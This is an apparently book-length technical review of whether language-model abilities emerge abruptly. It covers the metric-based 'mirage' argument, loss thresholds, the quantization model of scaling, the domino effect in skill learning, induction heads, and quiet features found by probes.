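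The third step is also weaker for multiple-choice tests than for exact match. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of the right one goes from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 as models grow. The grade for that question flips from 0 to 1. But if the questions on a test flip at different model sizes, the overall score rises gradually. The overall score jumps only if many questions flip at around the same size, and the grading rule doesn't explain why they would.

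### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples before each question. When an answer had four or five digits, the score for exact answers stayed low and then jumped as model size increased.

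They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. The models improved smoothly by this measure. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model gave exactly right answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the multiplication in step 3 predicts.

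Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that the new score, edit distance, is a poor measure of skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. They are right, but the purpose of the rescoring was to find out whether the models' outputs changed gradually, and counting wrong digits is a reasonable way to do that.

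Their second, stronger objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic axis to plot the results with extra questions. On that axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. The extra questions show that the small models scored above zero, but on an ordinary axis scores still rise steeply to the largest model.

The choice of models is also a problem. The largest of the four is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the results can't show whether performance rose smoothly in between. Brown and colleagues' original scores for three-digit addition include a 13-billion-parameter model in that gap, and those scores don't fit the explanation well.

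If token probabilities multiply to give accuracy, then the total loss on an answer is −ln(accuracy), however many tokens the answer has. On this assumption, the loss fell slowly from 6.5 to 4.7 as models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, then dropped to 2.5 at 13 billion, about twice the size. If the slow decline had continued as a power law, accuracy would have been about 1.2% at 13 billion parameters and 2.7% at 175 billion. It was actually 8.4% and about 80%.

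The calculation is rough because the smallest model got only three questions right. It also treats accuracy as the probability of the right answer. If a model always gives its most probable answer, its accuracy can rise quickly once right answers become more probable than wrong ones. Still, multiplying smoothly improving probabilities does not seem to account for the whole jump.

### Other scores and other networks

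For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated breakthroughness, which they call the "emergence score", for combinations of task, metric and model family across the rest of BIG-bench. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of the 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of those jumps came from multiple-choice grading or exact match.

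Berti and colleagues say the cut-off was too strict, because a combination counted only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a breakthroughness of 8.5. By the same cut-off, GPT-3's three-digit addition counts as a jump but its two-digit addition does not. But the hand-labelled list, which doesn't depend on this cut-off, supports the same conclusion.

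The 92% is harder to interpret. If most BIG-bench results use those two metrics, most of the jumps will appear under them even if the metrics don't cause the jumps. It is more useful to compare different scores for the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for several tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grading. When they replaced the grades with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

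"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps may be flukes. By its count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. Multiplying those figures gives about 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the total at about a million. With either total, a few combinations could look like jumps by chance.

For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. One set of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the score rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also appeared to gain the ability abruptly when they got credit only for classifying a whole sequence of images correctly. A third kind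 of network did the same with handwritten digits. These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps seen in language models.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had considered this objection in their original paper. For six BIG-bench tasks, they measured LaMDA's loss on the right answers as well as its score. The loss improved even among models whose scores were still close to chance, so there was progress that didn't show in the flat part of the curve.

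But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score jumped. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei describes the loss on one of these tasks, modified arithmetic, as only slightly smoother than the score. On another, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink. This is direct evidence against the first step of the mirage argument, though only for a few tasks and one family of models.

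Wei and colleagues also tried every other score that BIG-bench provided for three writing tasks. All of these scores jumped, including those that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four tasks that still jump under partial-credit scores: modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration, French-to-English translation and questions about the periodic table. The periodic table task is a doubtful example, because the hand-labelled list classes it as improving smoothly.

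Scores that give partial credit can also change abruptly. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference. In its usual form it gives zero if no run of four words matches, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and a similar score, ROUGE, can change sharply when the error rate changes only slightly. The kink in the loss is therefore better evidence than the jumps in BLEU.

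Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the facts in the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, even when the researchers measured it by loss. The scoring can't explain these jumps, but memorising facts about invented people does not require combining lower skills into a higher one.

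### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a broader challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of size. They tested checkpoints from throughout the training of the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

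On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues tried three scores: accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the Brier score. The first two began to improve at the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any ability to answer the questions.

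Their example is a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often, graded by Brier score, where lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model looks like a big improvement, but neither has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can do this, and Du and colleagues' models did not score below 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold.

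Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' results for LaMDA. They calculate that on all four tasks, only the largest model beat the Brier score from giving every option the same probability. The smooth curve may therefore show mainly that the smaller models became less confident in wrong answers. Du and colleagues had to guess how the original scores were scaled, but if they are right, rescoring removed the appearance of a jump without showing that the smaller models could do the tasks at all.

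An earlier study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), had seemed to support the mirage argument. It followed the OPT family of models through training and found that even tasks with high breakthroughness improved smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint. Du and colleagues point out that, in the same study, the probabilities of both the right and the wrong options rose during training and separated only near the end. The probability a model gives to the right answer can therefore rise for a long time without any improvement in its accuracy.

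Performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends at that threshold rather than jumping. The result counts against the claim that gradual scores always reveal steady progress, but it doesn't show that skills arrive all at once. Most of the evidence comes from checkpoints within training runs, because the smaller models that Du and colleagues trained to compare sizes scored close to chance on the four tests.

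A threshold in loss does imply a threshold in size if the amount of training text is fixed. Suppose loss follows the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the lowest loss that any size can reach, and N₀ and α are constants. Loss then reaches a threshold η when N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). Smaller models can reach the same loss by training on more text. This would help explain why LLaMA-13B outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, though better data may have contributed too. The value of 2.2 is specific to these models, because loss also depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

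### When only a perfect answer counts

Wei's main reply is that an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 isn't much use to them. A proof with one wrong step fails, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post argues that the same is true of long chains of reasoning.

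For such tasks, a steep rise in exact answers is a real change in what people can do with a model, even if the individual digits or steps improved gradually. The mirage argument can support a modest form of premise 3, since the whole improves suddenly as its parts gradually improve. But the parts in Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation are the tokens of a single answer, and no token is treated as a prerequisite for another.

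### Steepness, prediction and internal change

The dispute mixes three questions: whether the curve is steep, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether anything inside the model changed abruptly. Rescoring mainly helps with the first. For long sums, the number of exact answers can rise steeply while the number of wrong digits falls gradually, and both curves describe the same outputs correctly. For phonetic transliteration, however, the change is abrupt even when measured by the loss.

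A smooth curve across many models doesn't rule out sudden jumps within individual model families. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang, who compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. But if families improve suddenly at different sizes, their combined curve will be smooth, just as the average curve is for many learners who each improve abruptly.

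A steep rise can still be predictable. If researchers knew how the loss on each token would fall, they could calculate in advance when exact answers would become common. Wei writes that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such predictions using a smoother score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when.

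Some of the same researchers later found that a gradual score was not enough to make performance on multiple-choice tests predictable from scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely performance tracked training compute. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer among all possible continuations. That share fell to about 40% when they used the right answer's probability relative to the other options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

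Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% among all possible continuations and the only wrong option 0.8%. A larger model gives them 2% and 2.5%. The right answer has become twice as probable, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 56% to 44%, so the larger model chooses the wrong one. To predict the score, researchers would have to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale too.

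Rescoring cannot show whether a model changed abruptly inside, because it uses only the model's outputs. Scores can rise steeply after gradual internal change, as in grokking. A network could also reorganise quickly while its average score over many kinds of question rises smoothly. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs could fall into two clusters even on a continuous measure, so rescoring does not always remove the evidence of separate outcomes.

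*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. To find out, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing continuous scores with measurements of the network's internals across several model sizes and seeds, using the same prompts.

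## How separate skills can add up to a smooth loss curve

All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the contrast between GPT-3's smoothly falling loss and its sudden gains in addition. Loss is also an average over everything in a text, and sums make up a tiny share of it, so a model could learn to add all at once without visibly changing the average.

The total loss follows a smooth power law, which is harder to explain. If a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly, one would expect the loss to fall in irregular steps.

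### Counting the skills still missing

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation based on three assumptions. A network's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, and at any moment the network either has a given quantum or lacks it. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Networks learn the most used quanta first. Finally, the frequencies follow a power law, so that the kth most used quantum helps with a share of examples equal to

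p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1.

Suppose each example needs only one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta still has the higher loss on every example that needs one of the others. Adding up their shares, and approximating the sum by an integral, gives

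L_n − a = (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

The loss above its minimum therefore falls as n^(−α). If α is 0.5, for example:

| Skills learned, n | Examples that use the nth skill | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 2.4% |

Learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss to about a third. Each skill still lowers the loss in a step, but the nth step removes only about α/n of the loss that remained before it. For the hundredth skill that is 0.5%, which is too small to notice on a graph.

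The power law in the loss comes from the power law assumed for the frequencies. If all the skills were equally common, the loss would fall in a straight line as the network learned them. The other assumptions matter less. Michaud and colleagues also tried making the loss from lacking a skill larger for rarer skills, and the result was still close to a power law.

To relate skills to model size, they assume every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. For data, they assume a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, so rare quanta require more text. With α at 0.5, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but about 32 times the data. In general, loss falls as the −α power of model size and the −α/(α+1) power of data. Published scaling exponents are too scattered to confirm or refute this relationship. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*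 (2026) combines both limits in one formula for models trained repeatedly on the same text. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on multitask parity, in which each task has its own hidden bits. They used 500 tasks with three hidden bits each and set α to 0.4, which made the most common task about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

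The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the same way, a group of rats can appear to learn gradually when each rat learns in a single trial. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the number of hidden neurons from 10 to 500, or the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. Each task had a rough threshold below which the networks didn't learn it. The average loss approximately followed a power law in training time, number of neurons and number of examples.

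Loss fell faster with training steps than Michaud and colleagues had predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. This happened because a task ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, whereas they had expected learning time to be inversely proportional to frequency.

Abrupt learning can produce a smooth power law, but so can gradual learning. In the exactly solvable model by Nam and colleagues, every skill grows along a smooth S-shaped curve, and the total loss has the same exponents for size, data and training time as in the quantization model. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that each skill is learned all at once.

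Nam and colleagues also used one task to estimate that a network needs about 800 examples and four hidden neurons to learn each skill. They could then predict roughly when a network would learn four other tasks as data or width increased. The width predictions were less reliable because small networks sometimes learned a rare task and missed a more common one.

### Looking for quanta in language models

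The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from the Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. For the six smallest, average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cut the loss by about 17%. The largest model didn't fit the trend, and they left it out of the calculation.

On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single quantum. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens need several quanta and call them "polygenic", a genetics term for traits that depend on many genes.

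That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough quanta can reproduce any gradual curve. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that some tasks jumped from one model size to the next but improved gradually during training. The theory could explain this if a model learns many quanta, one after another, between those two levels of performance. Michaud and colleagues concede that it could be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. Some of the sharp drops may also be noise, because Michaud and colleagues did not have several seeds for each model size.

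They then tried to find individual quanta in the smallest model, which has 19 million parameters. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how training on each one would change its parameters. Tokens that would change the parameters in similar ways probably rely on the same part of the network, so the researchers grouped them together. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that came next in a sequence. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one group contained commas that followed phrases such as "all of a sudden".

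If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups, ranked from largest to smallest, should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement means little, because exponents within that range imply that a tenfold increase in model size could cut the loss by anywhere from 9% to 64%. When Michaud and colleagues applied the same method to a parity network with a known exponent of −1.4, they got about −1.1.

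The quantization model also has no prerequisites. Frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns skills, so it would learn long division before addition if long division came up more often. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, make the same criticism and add that the quanta that researchers find often don't correspond to skills people would recognise. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a graph of dependencies might be more realistic. Even if their current model is entirely correct, it doesn't support the idea that a network suddenly gains a higher skill once it has accumulated enough lower ones.

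### The domino effect

Skills can also follow one another closely when neither depends on the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times that its supplying a tenth as much training signal might suggest. It began to improve rapidly only when the network had finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect.

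The effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, the changes for two tasks add up, so the model makes slow progress on the rare task from the start. Adam, the popular optimizer used in this experiment, adjusts each change according to the size of recent gradients. An extreme version ignores the gradient's size and moves every parameter up or down by a fixed amount.

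Suppose that, under this extreme rule, the common task pushes a parameter down with strength 1 and the rare task pushes it up with strength 0.1. The parameter moves a full step down, and the rare task has no influence. Once the network has learned the common task, that push disappears, and the parameter moves a full step up. The network therefore starts learning the rare task only after it has learned the common one, but then learns it at full speed.

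Liu and colleagues describe this competition with a simple equation. Let uᵢ be the part of task i that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1, and let pᵢ be the task's frequency. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + N₀),

where η sets the speed of learning and N₀ represents wasted updates. Each task gets a share of the updates that depends on its frequency and on how much of it remains. If nothing is wasted and the frequencies are 1 and 0.1, the equation gives the following progress. One unit of time is how long either task would take alone.

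| Time | Common task, % learned | Rare task, % learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 99.9 | 50 |
| 1.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 |

The network finishes both tasks at time 2, whatever their frequencies. The two learning periods overlap less as the frequencies become more unequal. If the second task is a hundredth as common as the first, the network has learned 97% of the first and 3% of the second at time 1. In the limit, the network starts each task exactly when it finishes the previous one.

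Another experiment supports the idea that the tasks compete for the same parameters. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict the squares of two numbers, x and y, but y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs with different seeds, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x². When they split the network into two unconnected parts, one for each number, the two tasks took about the same time in most runs, so rarity alone did not cause the delay.

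Here the first skill had been hindering the second, so a fixed order of skills is not by itself evidence that the earlier ones are prerequisites for the later ones.

### Separating help from competition

Liu and colleagues also designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They trained a network on three equally common parities: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 through 4. The network began to learn the third task as soon as it mastered the other two. Competition might explain this too, because the parity of four bits gives a weaker signal at first.

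So they replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8. The new task is just as hard and faces the same competition from the other two tasks, but they contain no part of it. The network learned it much later, so the first two tasks had helped the network learn the original third task.

Removing the lower skills from training is a less exact test because it removes their competition as well as their help. In the earlier 16-bit parity experiment, the networks trained only on the composite task should have benefited from having no competing tasks. All 40 still failed, so the experiment is even stronger evidence for prerequisites than the count alone.

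The domino effect may also explain why rare tasks arrived early in the 500-task experiment. With α at 0.5, the tenth skill takes 32 times as long to learn as the first under the quantization model, but ten times as long under a strict domino model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several Adam settings, the scaling exponents for the best settings tended to fall between the two models' predictions. However, their models describe only performance on the training data and cannot be used to identify the skills in a real text.

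### Jumps beneath a smooth curve

If a smooth loss curve hides many jumps, researchers should be able to find some of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for them without choosing skills in advance. They measured the loss on each prediction separately. A training step changes the model's parameters in many directions at once, as a walk northeast moves you both north and east, so they also estimated how much of the change in each prediction's loss came from each direction. They then grouped predictions whose resulting curves had similar shapes.

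They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning three-digit addition. Grouping predictions by ordinary loss largely separated the digits of the answer by position, but it did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. When they also split the loss by direction, the purest group was 97% carries. Splitting by direction produces separate groups for every direction, so a pure one is more likely to appear by chance. But one of the top two directions had a group with 90% carries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

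Kangaslahti and colleagues also report that 35.5% of their groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, but even a perfectly smooth curve has such a point. The percentage therefore measures how many groups accelerated late, not how many changed abruptly. The curves for individual groups are better evidence of abrupt change, and some do contain sudden changes.

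The second test used a model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss overall, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For example, one group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups had sharp changes at different times, although the ordinary loss on the same predictions fell smoothly.

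These jumps in components of the loss need not be jumps in ability. Movement in one direction can lower the loss on a prediction while movement in another raises it, so a component can change sharply even when the prediction hardly changes. The method also requires many closely spaced checkpoints, and the researchers have tried it only on small models.

### Adding prerequisites to the quanta

Minniti and colleagues keep the idea of quanta but let one quantum depend on another. They began with 64 independent parity tasks that appeared at different frequencies. The network generally learned the common tasks first, and the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical task.

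Next, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 composed tasks, each of which combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both parities were odd and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one of the parities can determine the answer when that parity is even, which is half the time, and can do no better than chance otherwise. Its loss should therefore level off at half a bit. On the task they examined most closely, the loss did level off near half a bit, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

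They also show how a hierarchy could produce the power law that the original model assumes. A hierarchy has a few basic skills that are widely used and many specialised skills that are rarely used. If each further level of specialisation multiplies the number of skills by ten and makes each one about 32 times rarer, the frequencies follow a power law with α at 0.5, as in the first table. In networks trained on tasks with this structure, the exponents for model size came within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27%, and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. Since independent skills and a hierarchy can lead to the same power law, researchers cannot tell from the loss curve which of the two produced it.

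To look for quanta in a less artificial task, Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to turn numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from its checkpoints. The network acquired three of them almost completely before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest at separate times between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. The method assumes that each quantum is either relevant to a prediction or not, but it does not force quanta to appear suddenly, so the abrupt changes are some evidence of abrupt learning.

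A second model, built from these quanta, gave the same prediction as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Cutting the connections between its quanta made it much worse. This shows that the quanta depend on one another in the second model, but the original transformer may work differently.

The transformer did worst on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which its 300 training examples barely covered. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program for naming numbers, trained a model with the same structure as the program, and used that model's intermediate results as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy on these numbers rose from 62% to 89%. As in the parity experiments, training on parts of the task improved performance on the whole task, although here the targets came from a model that could already combine the parts. The researchers have not yet tried this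 on ordinary language, where they say complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

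## What changes inside a network when a skill appears, and why some runs miss it

The candidate quanta in the number-naming transformer came from a statistical method for sorting predictions. For a few skills, researchers have directly identified the parts of a network that carry them out, mostly attention heads, and tracked those parts across training checkpoints.

A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads that move information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It compares the query with another list, called a key, for every token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. An untrained head spreads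 its weight roughly evenly, while some trained heads put nearly all of it on one token, such as the previous one.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. If each word is one token, two heads in different layers can produce this guess:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now holds a record that "Mrs" came before.
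2. In a later layer, a second head has a query at the new "Mrs" that matches any position with a record of "Mrs". It puts most of its weight on "Dursley".
3. The second head copies the token it has found, which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word.

The second head is called an induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training, so researchers usually test for induction heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens.

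Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. To gauge how well each model used earlier text, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models never developed them, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

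The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, which learning to add would not do. Afterward, the models were much better at predicting repeated phrases in the opening of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Olsson and colleagues compare the change to melting ice based on how abrupt it was, not on evidence that it gets sharper in larger models.

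### Supplying the first component

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design. They replaced each key with a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This gives a head the information that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. One-layer models now learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it, whereas this experiment changed how the ability developed.

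The experiment also tests premise 1. When the researchers supplied the first component, the skill that depends on it appeared earlier. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) found the same dependence in a trained model, where removing both previous-token heads reduced an induction head's score on the matching test from 0.70 to 0.01.

The same paper transplanted a complete induction circuit, including its previous-token heads, into untrained models. After 30 million words of training, the transplant gave them about 80% of the benefit of starting from the whole donor model. But the benefit of starting from a donor was temporary, because models with a random start soon learned to do what the transplanted circuit does. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45% lower than with a random start after 10 million words and only 1% lower after 300 million.

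### When induction heads form, and how much they matter

The timing is surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates, where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and size made no significant difference. Results also varied little across three seeds.

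Induction heads never formed when the texts were 16 tokens or shorter, probably because such texts rarely repeat a pair of tokens. In natural text, the heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the opposite in a minimal artificial task, where the time before the heads formed grew with the square of the context length. The results may differ because longer natural texts contain more repetition.

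Later work has attributed a smaller role to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that these heads might account for most of what large models learn from their context, but their evidence for large models was only correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. For example, if a prompt lists countries with their capitals, function-vector heads help to represent "give the capital".

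Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads also seemed to reduce it, but some of those heads were also function-vector heads. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random.

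The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Except in the smaller models, induction heads mattered more for the 2022 measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. They also matter for continuing a sequence of arbitrary tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on such a task. But *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found heads that helped to convey a task and did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

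Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction during training. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. This would fit premise 2 well, but the order alone can't show that the simpler mechanism helps, because in the domino effect one skill regularly follows another without needing it.

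### Progress before the score moves

An attention head that forms within a short window may have been developing slowly before that window. The clearest evidence of this slow development comes from simpler networks.

Barak and colleagues found evidence that their parity networks weren't simply trying combinations at random until they found the right positions. In a random search, every attempt has the same chance of success, so some runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. The time a network took also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

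They argue instead that the gradient slightly favours the right positions from the start, and that training keeps amplifying them. They could solve the equations for a simplified network. Suppose there are 300 bits, each +1 or −1, in three blocks of 100, and one bit in each block matters. The network takes a weighted sum of each block, multiplies the three sums, and answers with the sign of the result. All the weights start at 1, and on average only the three that matter change. In suitable units of time, each of these follows

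dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

The other 99 bits in a block add noise of about 10, which hides the signal until w is about as large.

| Time | Weight on each bit that matters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

By time 0.5 the weight has doubled, but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. This hidden progress is continuous but not steady, because the weight's growth also speeds up.

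### Carries before sums

Addition, unlike parity, has intermediate results that a person would recognise. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including adding binary numbers and exploring a set of linked points. On six of them, the loss fell slowly or barely at all over a wide range of computation, then fell rapidly. They looked for intermediate results with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular quantity from a network's internal activity.

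The probes could also detect carries while the loss was still flat, at least for the early digits. They did much better than the same probes on a network with random weights. Naidu and colleagues call such intermediate results "quiet features".

A carry does not lower the loss by itself, probably because each digit of a binary sum is the parity of three bits: the two digits being added and the carry. As in the parity tasks, knowing only some of these bits gives almost no information about the answer, at least after the first few positions. A network could therefore learn to compute carries well before its predictions improve.

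The researchers then erased individual features from trained networks and compared the damage with that from erasing a random direction in the network's activity.

| Task and feature | Loss, nothing erased | Loss, feature erased | Loss, random direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | almost 0 | 0.031 | almost 0 |
| 16-bit addition, next digit of the first number | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
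| 32-bit addition, next digit of the first number | almost 0 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Exploring linked points, list of points to visit next | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Most of the features clearly matter to the finished networks. This somewhat supports the idea that components accumulate before a skill appears, the part of premise 3 with the least evidence from large language models. But erasing a carry from a network that can already add doesn't show that learning carries caused the earlier drop in loss. A better test would be to suppress carries throughout the period when the loss is flat and check whether it still drops.

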